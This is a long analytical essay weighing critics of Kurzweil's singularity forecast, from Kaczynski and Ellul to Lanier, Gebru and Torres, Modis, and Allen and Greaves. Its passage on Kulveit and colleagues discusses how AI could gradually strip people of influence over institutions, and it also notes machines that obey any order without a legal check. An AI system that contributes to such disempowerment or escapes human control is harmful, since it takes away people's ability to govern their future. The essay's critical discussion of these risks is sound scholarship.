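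Moen accepts part of the reasoning, agreeing that competition puts those who show restraint at a disadvantage, so people face a problem of coordination as well as prediction. He notes that Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who favour using technology to improve human beings, have similar worries. Unlike Kaczynski, they think a very good future is also possible, and they recommend research on the risks and stronger international institutions.

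### Care for people whom nobody needs

Kaczynski considers the objection that governments already look after many people who do no work for them, including the very old, the severely disabled and prisoners serving life sentences. He answers that organisations still need the majority of people, who feel compassion for others and would bitterly resent a system that might discard them in old age. Once machines do all the useful work, he argues, the majority's feelings will no longer matter. He expects organisations to get rid of people in stages to limit the risk of rebellion.

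Kaczynski thinks this may have started. He cites government cuts to pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe and rising poverty in America, relying mostly on newspapers and news magazines. When American household incomes then rose, he attributed the rise to the business cycle. A few years of budget cuts after a financial crisis could just as easily be part of that cycle, so his evidence for a permanent trend is weak.

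*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by six researchers who aren't hostile to technology, gives the second premise better support. It argues that people could lose control over their future through a series of small improvements in AI, even if no machine ever seized power. At present people influence large institutions explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions depend on human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it can't ignore all of them for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

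Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI replaces human workers. They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others, since a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to change the law. They compare the danger to that in rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or other resources. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work and are often less responsive to them.

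Norway is a partial counterexample. Its democracy was well established before oil companies found large reserves there in 1969, and it has survived the oil wealth. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway is encouraging evidence that good institutions can survive some loss of citizens' leverage, but in Kaczynski's scenario they would have to survive a much greater loss.

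Votes can partly replace usefulness as a reason for governments to support people. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who do no paid work, partly because so many of them vote. Part of what makes a government respect votes has always been that police officers and soldiers might refuse to help a leader who ignored an election. Replacing those officers and soldiers with machines that obeyed every order would remove this check, unless somebody built the machines to put the law above orders.

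Ownership might also protect people. A landlord doesn't have to be useful to anyone as long as courts enforce the rent, and people who owned machines could live on what the machines earned. Their share of total wealth could still shrink quickly. Suppose that people own half of all wealth and it grows by only 10 percent a year because they spend part of their income, while machine-run companies own the other half, reinvest everything and grow by 30 percent a year. After twenty years the people would be nearly seven times richer, but they would own only about 3.4 percent of the total. They could live very well if courts still enforced their property rights and if the price of food, land and energy didn't rise faster than their wealth, as Moravec worried it would. Kulveit and colleagues argue that law, ownership and redistribution all depend on a state that might have escaped human control,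 so none of them is an independent safeguard.

Kaczynski needs a stronger claim than this, because his theory holds that caring for useless people puts a system at a competitive disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on what the care costs. In the abundance that Kurzweil forecasts, the economy might be a thousand times larger than needed to keep everyone comfortable, so care would take 0.1 percent of output. If this cut a state's growth from 10 percent a year to 9.99 percent, the state would after a century be less than 1 percent behind a rival that provided no care.

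Rich systems could therefore probably spare enough to treat people well, but competition would give them no reason to. People would have to build that reason into institutions and machines while they still had the power to. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI over important decisions, and strengthening democratic control. Kaczynski thinks such efforts are futile because no society can steer its own development.

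Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that even Kulveit and colleagues are too deterministic. He complains that in their account every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects movements, countermovements and serious conflict to change the course of events. This objection applies even more strongly to Kaczynski. But resistance needs leverage, and a strike by workers whom nobody needs would achieve very little, so resistance is most likely to succeed early. It might start early, since Jedlička expects people to react to the prospect of advanced AI well before the most powerful systems arrive.

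### Machines, hybrids and uploaded minds

Kaczynski thinks machines could make people superfluous just by being better at the technical decisions that help the dominant systems survive and spread in the short term. They wouldn't have to match the whole range of human thought, pass the Turing test, understand music or show tact. He even doubts that those systems will ever need a machine with general intelligence. If he is right, his argument would hold even if Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 failed.

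However, Kaczynski assumes his conclusion when he dismisses the social skills because they "will have no application if humans are to be eliminated anyway". Until people are gone, companies have to sell things to them and governments have to persuade them. A machine that could make only technical decisions would need human colleagues for this work, and by his own theory a system that neglected its short-term needs would lose. So either people stay useful for longer than he says, or the machines have to be more capable than he says. This objection does little to support Kurzweil's forecast, because Kurzweil expects machines to master the social skills too.

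The fourth premise is about people who had merged with machines. Kaczynski argues that a hybrid would keep its biological parts only until cheaper or better artificial ones became available. Love, compassion, a sense of beauty and the desire for freedom would also be lost, because they would interfere with the work. An uploaded mind would have to change in the same way until it had nothing in common with a human one.

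Kurzweil partly agrees, since he expects hardly any of a hybrid's thinking to stay in its original neurons. He and Kaczynski disagree more about what would survive the change. Kaczynski says compassion evolved because bands of hunters did best when their members helped one another. By the same reasoning, hybrids that had to cooperate might do better if they kept some form of compassion, though they might feel it only for one another and not for people who had not merged.

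### Faster change and shorter lives

Kaczynski notes that around 99.9 percent of all species have died out, and argues that any competition among evolving things has a similar outcome. He adds that extinctions become more frequent when the environment changes quickly, though he admits that he has no explicit authority for this and relies mainly on common sense. Because Kurzweil predicts explosive change, Kaczynski concludes that hybrids and uploaded minds would have quite short lives.

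Very long lives are fragile. At a 1 percent risk of death each year, only about one person in 23,000 would live another thousand years. For an even chance of doing so, the yearly risk would have to stay below 0.07 percent throughout. Kurzweil's backed-up minds would need somebody to keep maintaining the backups, and Kaczynski would ask what reason anybody would have to do it.

Suppose that the risk depends on the amount of progress rather than the passage of time, and that it is 1 percent for each year's worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. On Kurzweil's model, a calendar year around 2100 brings about a thousand years of such progress, so the average survival time would be about five weeks. But Kurzweil also expects minds to run much faster. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience those five weeks as roughly a century. Acceleration would then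 shorten lives in calendar time, but they would feel shorter only to people who still thought at the old speed.

The claim that the risk rises with progress is also doubtful. Technology changed faster in the twentieth century than in the eighteenth, yet people lived longer. Kaczynski can reply that organisations still needed healthy workers then, but in that case the danger comes from people becoming useless, which could happen at any pace of technological change. The extinction of a species also does not show how long its individual members lived.

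### The forecast as a religion

Kaczynski thinks the people he calls "techies" hold their beliefs so confidently, on so little evidence about society, that the beliefs are best explained as a kind of religion, which he names "Technianity". The singularity corresponds to the Day of Judgment in Christianity or the revolution in Marxism, and the technological utopia to the Kingdom of God or the workers' paradise. The techies are the chosen few, like true believers or the proletariat, and they expect eternal life, which Marxism does not offer. He grants that this isn't yet strictly a religion because it has no agreed doctrine. Millenarian cults, which expect a sudden transformation of the world, tend to appear at times of crisis, and Kaczynski takes this as a sign that the techies are anxious about the future and have made up a myth to escape their anxiety.

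Kurzweil had already responded to this comparison. As Kaczynski quotes him, he said he had not been "searching for an alternative to customary faith" and had come to his views through his work on technology trends. Kaczynski replies that St Paul wasn't searching for a new faith either, and was persecuting Christians until the moment of his conversion.

That is a fair point about psychology, because people can acquire a religious belief without looking for one. But it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true. Someone may believe in next year's eclipse only because a priest announced it, and the eclipse will still happen. The comparison also fits Kaczynski himself, who describes a corrupt age heading for catastrophe. If the resemblance refuted Kurzweil's forecast, it would also refute Kaczynski's.

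The comparison can still make readers look for wishful thinking. Kurzweil was born in 1948, wants to live indefinitely, and forecasts a singularity for the year he would turn 97. This is a good reason to check his dates against data he did not choose.

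## Critics who fear for human limits and self-government

Some of Kurzweil's critics, including the political theorist Langdon Winner and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, care little whether a singularity would come in 2045 or 2095. They ask who chose it and what would become of the people who lived through it. Some accept the forecast and dread it, some think it is false, and some believe the forecast itself does harm because powerful people act on it.

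### Ellul and the growth of technique

Kaczynski took much of his picture of society from Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist whose *The Technological Society* came out in French in 1954. Ellul's subject is "technique", by which he means all the methods that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, including accounting and advertising as well as engines.

Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, sets out Ellul's reasoning and gives a name to the family of ideas it belongs to. "Autonomous technology" is his label for every claim that technology has slipped out of human control and follows a course of its own. Winner admits that the idea looks bizarre, since people make all the machines. Ellul reaches it in four steps:

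1. People in every modern trade believe in better methods and work together to find them.
2. An advance in one field supplies parts for others. The internal combustion engine led to the car and also to the submarine.
3. The stock of possible combinations therefore keeps growing, and progress is geometric.
4. At each stage the existing methods largely settle what the next one will be. Anyone who is up to date can find it, so it matters little who does.

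Ellul concludes that human decisions affect the details of technical progress but hardly affect its course.

The second and third steps are close to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Ellul also allowed for S-curves, since he thought that any single technique might meet a barrier but that technique as a whole faced none. He outlined the law half a century before Kurzweil, though without the data or the dates, and considered it a misfortune. But he did not expect a singularity. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) warns readers not to imagine that technologies will develop indefinitely, and dismisses the futures in films such as *Alphaville* and *2001* as a myth that will never come true. He feared a less dramatic outcome, a society that decides every question by efficiency.

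There is good evidence for part of the fourth step. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had the telephone even if one of them had never worked on it. But this doesn't show that nobody can choose which fields to pursue. Winner quotes an enthusiast who was certain that supersonic airliners would come, and "Super-Super SST's" after them, because mankind would never settle for the Boeing 747. The US Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. Ellul grants that governments make choices like this one but calls them insignificant beside the whole, though it is hard to think of a decision he would have called significant.

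Defenders of modern technology usually reply that people are behind all modernization. Inventors follow their own ideas, and governments subsidize some developments and ban others. Winner presents this view fairly and says that it sounds like common sense. Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry, put it more sharply: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." This is probably the best answer to Ellul, because it gives people someone to argue with. Kurzweil can't easily use it, however, because he has said that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics cannot be stopped. He therefore agrees with Ellul that nobody is in charge, but unlike Ellul he is glad of it.

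### Winner's sleepwalkers

Winner argues that people could choose how new technologies rearrange their lives but let it happen without discussion, so he calls their condition somnambulism, or sleepwalking, rather than determinism. He compares technology to legislation because a power grid or a motorway network, like a constitution, can settle how people live for decades. He likens the public's inattention to such systems to the American founders sleeping through the Philadelphia convention of 1787. In his view, rules about costs and side effects do not address most of this influence, since a city can make its cars clean and safe and still leave its residents unable to manage without a car.

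He also criticises those who welcome machines as the next stage of evolution, a view older than Kurzweil's books. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had already called the machine "our successor" and saw nothing to regret. Winner thinks the argument is circular. Its proponents treat technologies as species that vary and spread, which leaves out the people who make choices, and then present the unimportance of people as a discovery. Kurzweil's first premise, that technology is an evolutionary process, is open to the same objection. Winner has since extended the political side of this criticism to forecasts of a posthuman future, arguing that if merging with machines is destiny, nobody has to ask the public whether it wants to merge.

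Kurzweil's best answer is that the public does decide, through the market, one purchase at a time. This is real consent, and it is better than a vote in one respect, since a minority can buy what the majority dislikes. Winner thinks this consent is weak, and says people consent to most technologies much as they consent to let eucalyptus trees go on growing in Australia. The freedom to refuse can also shrink. The first people who could afford cars were free to do without them, but many of their grandchildren were not, because shops and employers had moved to the edge of town. People might likewise lose the freedom to turn down a better memory once every employer expected one.

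Winner is wary of offering a programme, but he suggests some rules. The people who will live with a technology should help design it, and nonexperts should be able to understand it. It should also be easy to alter. He considers a technology worse if it makes people more dependent.

Winner also proposes an experiment called epistemological Luddism. He credits the original Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, with sensibly asking whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. In his experiment, a group agrees to do without the car, the television or the telephone for a time and observes which habits and discomforts follow, before deciding whether to take it back and in what form.

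People could give up the telephone for a while to find out what life is like without it, but they could not do the same with a free-living replicator, because nobody can switch it off. They could try living without Kurzweil's brain nanobots, which could leave on request, but by then the artificial part of the mind might be making most of the decision about whether to remove them.

### McKibben's engineered child

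In *Enough* (2003), McKibben accepts much of the forecast. He thinks that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology are approaching very fast and that each could carry humanity past a point of no return. The Nation's *Germline Warfare* notes that he partly follows Bill Joy. But Joy is mainly afraid that the technologies will go wrong, while McKibben is at least as afraid that they will work. Salon's *Faster! Stronger! Less human!* (2003) said that the book could be called a suicide-prevention manual for the human race.

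McKibben's main example is a girl whose parents bought her an artificial chromosome before she was born. At sixteen she is unaccountably happy. She may be falling in love, or the chromosome may be raising her serotonin, and she has no way to find out which. If her parents also paid for more intelligence, she may wonder whether that is why she questions everything, and McKibben writes that she "won't be sure if even the questions are hers."

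McKibben (2003) makes a similar point about effort in *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, where he describes running a marathon in Ottawa at the age of 41. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and twenty minutes, which would qualify him for the Boston marathon but impress nobody else. By about mile 23, the race had become a contest between his body and his will. A runner whose parents had bought him better muscles and greater endurance could run the race faster, but in McKibben's view he would learn less about himself, because the effort would not be fully his own.

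Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits, reply that human beings have always altered themselves, for example by wearing glasses, drinking coffee and vaccinating babies who can't agree to it. In an article for The Christian Century, McKibben answers by comparing weapons. A rifle was in some ways a deadlier bow, and people could think about it with the ideas they already had. Nuclear weapons raised questions about the end of the world that no gun had raised. The comparison shows that a series of small extensions can end in something new, but not that changing a child's genes is such a case.

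In the dispute about consent, McKibben complains that engineered children are the only people left with no choice at all. The libertarian magazine Reason replies that good health, a stronger body and a cleverer brain would give children more choices. Bailey, in *Enough already*, accuses McKibben of genetic essentialism, the belief that genes fix who a person is. McKibben's example seems to assume this to some extent, since a girl with ordinary genes didn't choose her serotonin level either and could have the same doubts about her happiness.

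The difference is that somebody intended the engineered girl to be happy. That intention hardly matters for resistance to disease, because a healthy person can pursue almost any aim. It matters much more for another of McKibben's examples, a child whose parents engineer her for piety, as the biophysicist Gregory Stock had proposed. Her parents would have tried to decide what she believes, and if the engineering worked, she could never be sure that she had found God for herself. Parents also try to shape belief through Sunday school, but children can rebel against that. The argument therefore supports a ban on engineering character better than a ban on engineering health.

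McKibben also can't base his case about athletes on fairness. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher, pointed out in The Atlantic Monthly (2004) that some athletes have always had better genes than others, and nobody thinks this makes sport unfair. This objection doesn't apply to the marathon example, since McKibben wasn't trying to beat anyone. But he inherited his own talent for running, and he would have to explain why a genetic advantage spoils a person's effort if it comes from a clinic but not if it comes by chance.

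His argument about competition between parents is less philosophical and perhaps stronger. Bailey quotes him as calling these the most "anti-choice" technologies anyone has thought of, and as saying they would rob parents of their liberty first. If most parents in a town bought extra height, the others would have to buy it too or have short children, and once everyone had bought it, nobody would stand out. Enhancement is not always a contest like this. A child who resists malaria is better off even if all her neighbours do too, and a cleverer medical researcher benefits everybody. But parents who felt they had to keep up would struggle to tell the useful purchases from the wasteful ones.

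### Lanier on people and software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to create virtual reality, rejects the forecast that McKibben accepts. His *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) attacks a set of beliefs he calls cybernetic totalism. Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008) reprints the start of his list, which begins with the beliefs that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. Another is that subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter. Lanier accepts the computer as a metaphor but objects to treating it as the only one, which he compares to moving from humble science to dogmatic religion.

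The believers tend to be the people who build the machines, so their creed gets what Lanier calls a "free ride" on the technology. He thinks this could make it more powerful than any earlier religion or political system. The harm doesn't depend on whether the forecast comes true. A programmer who assumes that people are information processors will tend to leave out whatever the program can't represent, and users may then adapt to the program. For example, a borrower might take out a loan he doesn't need in order to improve his credit score. Lanier has often raised a similar worry about the Turing test, which a machine could pass either because it became more intelligent or because the judge came to expect less of people.

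In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil agrees that subjective experience is real and important, and says that people dismiss it because science can't measure it. But he thinks a person is essentially a pattern. His best evidence is that the body replaces most of its matter over the years while the person stays the same. This is a good reason to think that people are not particular collections of atoms, but a weaker one to think that they are only patterns. Kurzweil's own puzzle, in which a copy of him wakes up while he is still lying in bed, suggests that the pattern view may be missing something.

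Lanier's other main argument, in *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (2001), is that software has not kept up with the rapid gains in hardware. Large programs are brittle and have to work with older programs that nobody fully understands. A faster chip does nothing to make them more reliable, so a computer with the raw capacity of a brain might only crash faster. *Wired* printed a version of the essay with a subtitle that said stupid software would save the future.

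In his reply, Kurzweil points to speech recognition. By his figures, a program in 1985 cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words and took three hours to adapt to each speaker. In 2000, one cost $50, recognized 100,000 words and took five minutes. That is a great improvement in a single product with a well-defined task, but Lanier was complaining about how hard it is to build large, complicated systems that work, so they could both be right. Kurzweil's case has become stronger since then because the most capable artificial intelligence now comes from training large neural networks on data, as he suggested in 2001, and nobody has to write out everything they can do line by line. Bad code has not stopped machines from becoming more capable, though Lanier's worry about reliability remains because trained networks make mistakes of their own.

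Lanier also expected software costs to keep the benefits of biology expensive, which he thought would be partly fortunate. If near-immortality were cheap, he reasoned, the planet would run out of room, and the biological weapons that Joy feared would probably be cheap too. The world could absorb a small number of very old people for a long time. This reassurance is odd, since it means that only the rich would stop dying.

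### The Luddites and the Machine

Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian and campaigner for small communities, published *Rebels Against the Future* in 1995. He begins with the Luddites, whom he sees as defending a way of life. They opposed only the machinery that they believed would harm the common good. In 1812 Parliament made breaking a textile frame punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the weaving districts. Sale concludes that states will always take industry's side. He also argues that no technology is neutral, and that only people who have learned to live within nature's limits can be trusted with machines.

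Sale doesn't believe that the curve will reach a singularity, because he expects industrial civilization to collapse first. Unless its own members bring it down, he thinks, it will fall within a few decades from its excesses. (He had a bet on this with Kevin Kelly.)

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner, makes a related case in *Against the Machine* (2025). The Machine is his name for the system of industry, commerce, government and habits of mind that is remaking nature and people. Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of the result as "a left-brain paradise, all straight lines and concrete car parks." Wayfare's *Choosing God or the Machine* connects the idea with Ellul's concept of technique.

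Kingsnorth, unlike Winner or Sale, gives it a religious meaning. The review *‘Against the Machine’ should be discussed everywhere* (2025) quotes him as saying that the upheavals in the West have historical, technological and "ultimately spiritual" roots. According to *Against the Machine?*, a Catholic review in Crisis Magazine, he connects artificial intelligence with the Antichrist. He thus takes the idea of a superhuman machine more seriously than Lanier does, and expects much worse from it than Kurzweil does.

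The optimists' usual reply is that most people lived short and hungry lives before industry, though whether technology has made life better is a large, separate question. Kelly also has an answer that doesn't depend on health or income. He observes that people all over the world leave beautiful villages for crowded city slums because the city gives them more choices. A girl who wants to be an engineer may feel trapped in a village that a novelist sees as a community. Sale could fairly say that many of these migrants have no real choice, because someone has taken their land or undercut their trade, as the power looms did to the English weavers. But this is probably not true of all of them, and many who could go home stay in the city.

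A more specific complaint about Kingsnorth is that his target is too large. Gray (2025), in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth*, quotes him as saying that "The left and corporate capitalism now function like a pincer," with one side breaking up the culture and the other selling the pieces. The New Atlantis' *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* calls his critique frustratingly broad but adds that this doesn't make him wrong. If car parks, corporations and the people who protest against corporations all belong to the Machine, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Sale's narrower claim, that new machinery can destroy a particular community, is easy to test and sometimes true.

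### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus on who pays for artificial intelligence and why. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, examines why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do almost any intellectual task. On a web page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, mocks the promise of utopia for "the measly price" of seven trillion dollars.

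The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to people using technology to transform themselves or their successors. Max More was a leader of the extropians, and Kurzweil is the best-known singularitarian. Rationalism here means a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

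Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the effort to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and that many of its prejudices survive in them. They say that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid answering for the harm they do now. They also object to the use of human extinction to justify costly projects. For example, if ten million billion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today, so almost any present harm looks small by comparison.

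The critics' history is partly right. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. But an idea is not wrong just because its early supporters held bad views. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did much to found modern statistics, were also committed eugenicists, and their methods still work. To complete the argument, critics have to show that the old attitudes shape what companies build today.

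Several people have objected to the grouping. James Hughes, a sociologist who favours left-wing transhumanism, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, after the acronym had begun to spread but before the paper was published. They compared the theory to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored the long history of futurism on the left. Members of the supposed bundle also disagree about the main question. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide halt to developing more powerful AI, while Kurzweil wants development to continue. Globaia cautions, in a digest of the paper, that not everyone connected with these ideologies holds all of the views.

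Gebru and Torres fairly answer that, despite their disagreement, people who warn that AGI could kill everyone and people who promise that it will save everyone both present it as the most important invention in history, and both may attract money to it. But this makes it hard for anyone to fall outside their theory, since it counts both support and opposition as signs of the same ideology.

They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which somebody can write safety protocols, and this advice doesn't depend on any of this history. A hospital can test a program that reads X-rays against thousands of cases with known diagnoses, but nobody can list everything that an all-purpose machine might do. Developers can correctly reply that they test general systems for particular uses, and that a general system is often more useful than a hundred narrow ones, but this testing still leaves other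 uses untested.

The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, criticizes the forecasts more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Kurzweil mistakes temporary exponential growth for a law of nature, and that plans for cities on Mars ignore the radiation, the poisonous soil and the lack of air. He says Earth was a better place to live than Mars even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit. He thinks billionaires like these visions because they turn every problem into one that technology and growth can solve, and because they promise an escape from all limits, including death and moral rules. He considers the forecast false, and also harmful because it draws money and attention away from problems such as climate change.

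The reply to Kaczynski's comparison with religion also applies to Becker's account of the billionaires' motives, but Becker's case doesn't rest on that account, since he also argues from physics and biology. His weakest target, a city on Mars, may also be his best known. Showing that such a city is a fantasy doesn't show that a machine can't outthink people, and Kurzweil's argument doesn't depend on Mars.

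### What they would do about it

Becker favours heavy taxes on the largest fortunes, which he hopes would reduce a few men's power to impose their visions on everyone else. Kingsnorth says the decline of the West is "not a matter of the wrong people being in charge". Their books came out in the same year, and if either author is right, the other's remedy is mostly wasted effort.

If a government took over the leading AI companies and ran them for the public, Becker, Gebru and Torres could count this as progress, as long as the new managers were accountable and stuck to useful tasks. Ellul would expect very little from it, because public officials would pursue efficiency too. Winner would ask what sort of system the government was running, because he thinks that some technologies suit a democracy and others undermine it, whoever owns them. He would still object to a machine that only a handful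 of experts could understand.

McKibben is more hopeful about politics than Ellul and asks for less than Winner. He later founded 350.org, a campaign against climate change, and he believes a society can refuse a few technologies without giving up the rest. For example, he accepts treatments that alter a patient's own cells but objects to changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. Sale regards reform from inside the system as almost hopeless. Kingsnorth has largely replaced campaigning with personal refusal, faith and attachment to a place. In a sympathetic review, *Rerouting to find meaning*, Wainwright says Kingsnorth offers no neat answers. Lanier wants engineers to think differently about the people who use their work, which requires neither a revolution nor a law.

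Ellul is less fatalistic than he seems. Winner quotes his warning to American readers that events will go as he describes "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". Winner agrees that people must do this, but doubts that anyone yet knows how. When Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist, wrote that people could tear down or modify technology at will, Winner called the idea almost pure fantasy, because new systems have to fit among those that already fill the available space. He had watched the counterculture of the 1960s try to change society by changing its consciousness, and he says that managers adopted its fashions but the technological structures stayed as they were.

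The Amish come closest to practising what Winner recommends. Many of their communities keep the telephone out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed, because they have considered how it affects family life. They show that a group can judge technologies one at a time and live with the results. But they can do this because they share a faith and can exclude members who break the rules, which few other communities would accept. Their method also protects only their way of life. It would not protect them from a plague engineered elsewhere or from the decisions of a government that had come to depend on machines.

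## Whether the acceleration is real and will last

Kurzweil's dates depend on a curve that keeps getting steeper until the 2040s. His critics say that all growth reaches a limit, that discoveries get harder to make, and that most of the economy has progressed more slowly than computing. Enough time has passed since 2001 to compare the curve with the machines companies sell. The newest evidence concerns AI systems that help build their own successors, which might offset the growing difficulty of research.

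### Ceilings

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis holds that natural growth never stays exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes it with the logistic equation

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

where M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. The equation follows from assuming that growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the room that remains. A rumour spreads this way, since it needs some people who know it and others who don't.

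A ceiling on growth can be hard to detect. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every period. One has no ceiling, and the others have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
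| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

A forecaster whose measurements are accurate to about 10 percent could not tell these apart after six periods, even though the lowest ceiling is by then only 17 times the quantity.

Modis estimates how much growth is left in Kurzweil's trends. When an S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential curve is 15 percent above it, so a trend that is just beginning to fall below an exponential has a ceiling about seven times its present level. He argues that the trends can't be at a much earlier stage, because a process at less than 10 percent of its final size could not yet seriously affect society. If so, they can grow by only about another factor of ten.

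The 10 percent rule is the weak step. Computers had already changed a great deal of office work by 1993, when Intel's Pentium chip had about 3 million transistors, a thousandth of the number on the Intel chip that Modis marked on his graph for 2012.

Kurzweil usually answers critics like Modis that a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. Modis replies that successive small S-curves add up to a large one, which levels off too. In his model, the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards either end. By this model, a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and sees the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to could conclude that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted, while Kurzweil would take the same observation as a sign of acceleration. Comparing how much each new method adds can show who is right, because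 in Modis's model the steps near the end are smaller as well as shorter. In computing, the steps have not become smaller so far, since integrated circuits have brought larger gains than any of the four paradigms before them.

Modis has made enough forecasts that his method can be tested. He fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would account for at most 2.3 percent of all deaths, when many people feared far worse. The share leveled off near that figure by 1995, and better drugs then brought it down.

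His ceilings for technology have been much too low. He thought Internet use had levelled off at 72 percent of Americans and would reach only 33 percent of people outside the United States and the European Union within ten years. More than nine in ten Americans and about two-thirds of people worldwide now use it. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before it stopped growing. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many as the chip on his graph. He also found that a logistic curve fitted the past output of the American economy about three times better than an exponential one, and predicted that growth would keep slowing from 2013. Growth averaged about 2.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2024, with no steady decline.

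Modis can defend the Internet forecast because he allowed that a new S-curve might begin after a decade or so of slow growth. But this defense lets him explain a broken trend by adding another curve, which is what he objects to in Kurzweil.

### Choosing the milestones

Modis has a stronger case about the graph of milestones that Kurzweil uses to trace acceleration back to the origin of life. Kurzweil took some of the data from Modis, who had combined thirteen lists of great events, one of them his own. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis fitted a logistic curve to the same events and concluded that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. In an abstract of *The Singularity Myth* (2005), his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis complains of missing definitions, careless checking of data and a failure to estimate uncertainties. The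 dates are also less precise than they look on a graph, because many are averages of several events that Modis grouped together.

The choice of events alone can produce the line. The gap between one milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the first milestone to the present, so no point on Kurzweil's graph can lie above the diagonal. A list that becomes more crowded towards the present will put most of its points not far below it. People crowd their lists towards the present because they know and care more about recent events. A historian in 1900 might have listed the railway, the telegraph, the telephone and the electric light, and found the gaps shrinking towards 1900. Combining fifteen lists doesn't remove this bias, because their authors all lived at about the same time.

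A better test is to predict milestones that haven't happened yet. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written about twenty years after his original forecast, Modis reports that the exponential version predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he finds none. His logistic version predicts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The result favours him only mildly, because what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgement. For example, someone could count the smartphone as the first of the predicted milestones, arriving a year early.

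### Research that gets harder

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the argument from difficulty in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes it. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thinks none of these is likely to succeed by 2045. Scientists have barely begun to understand the brain, so understanding it in detail by then would require research to accelerate enormously.

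Allen and Greaves expect progress to slow because of what they call the "complexity brake". *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes them as saying that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

Kurzweil replied in *MIT Technology Review*, which had printed their article. He repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify a separate design for every part of the brain. He also gave evidence that software improves. A planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The gain is impressive, but it concerns a single type of problem that a program can solve exactly.

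Since then, engineers have made most of their progress in AI by training large neural networks, which did not require a detailed theory of how the brain works. The "complexity brake" that Allen and Greaves described therefore did not stop AI, though they may well have been right about neuroscience, and the brake would still bear on Kurzweil's plans for uploading minds.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures a more general obstacle to acceleration, the falling productivity of researchers. The economists divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on chips kept rising by about 35 percent a year, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to growth had fallen by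 about 7 percent a year. The economists estimate that with only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, today's industry would increase density by about 2 percent a year.

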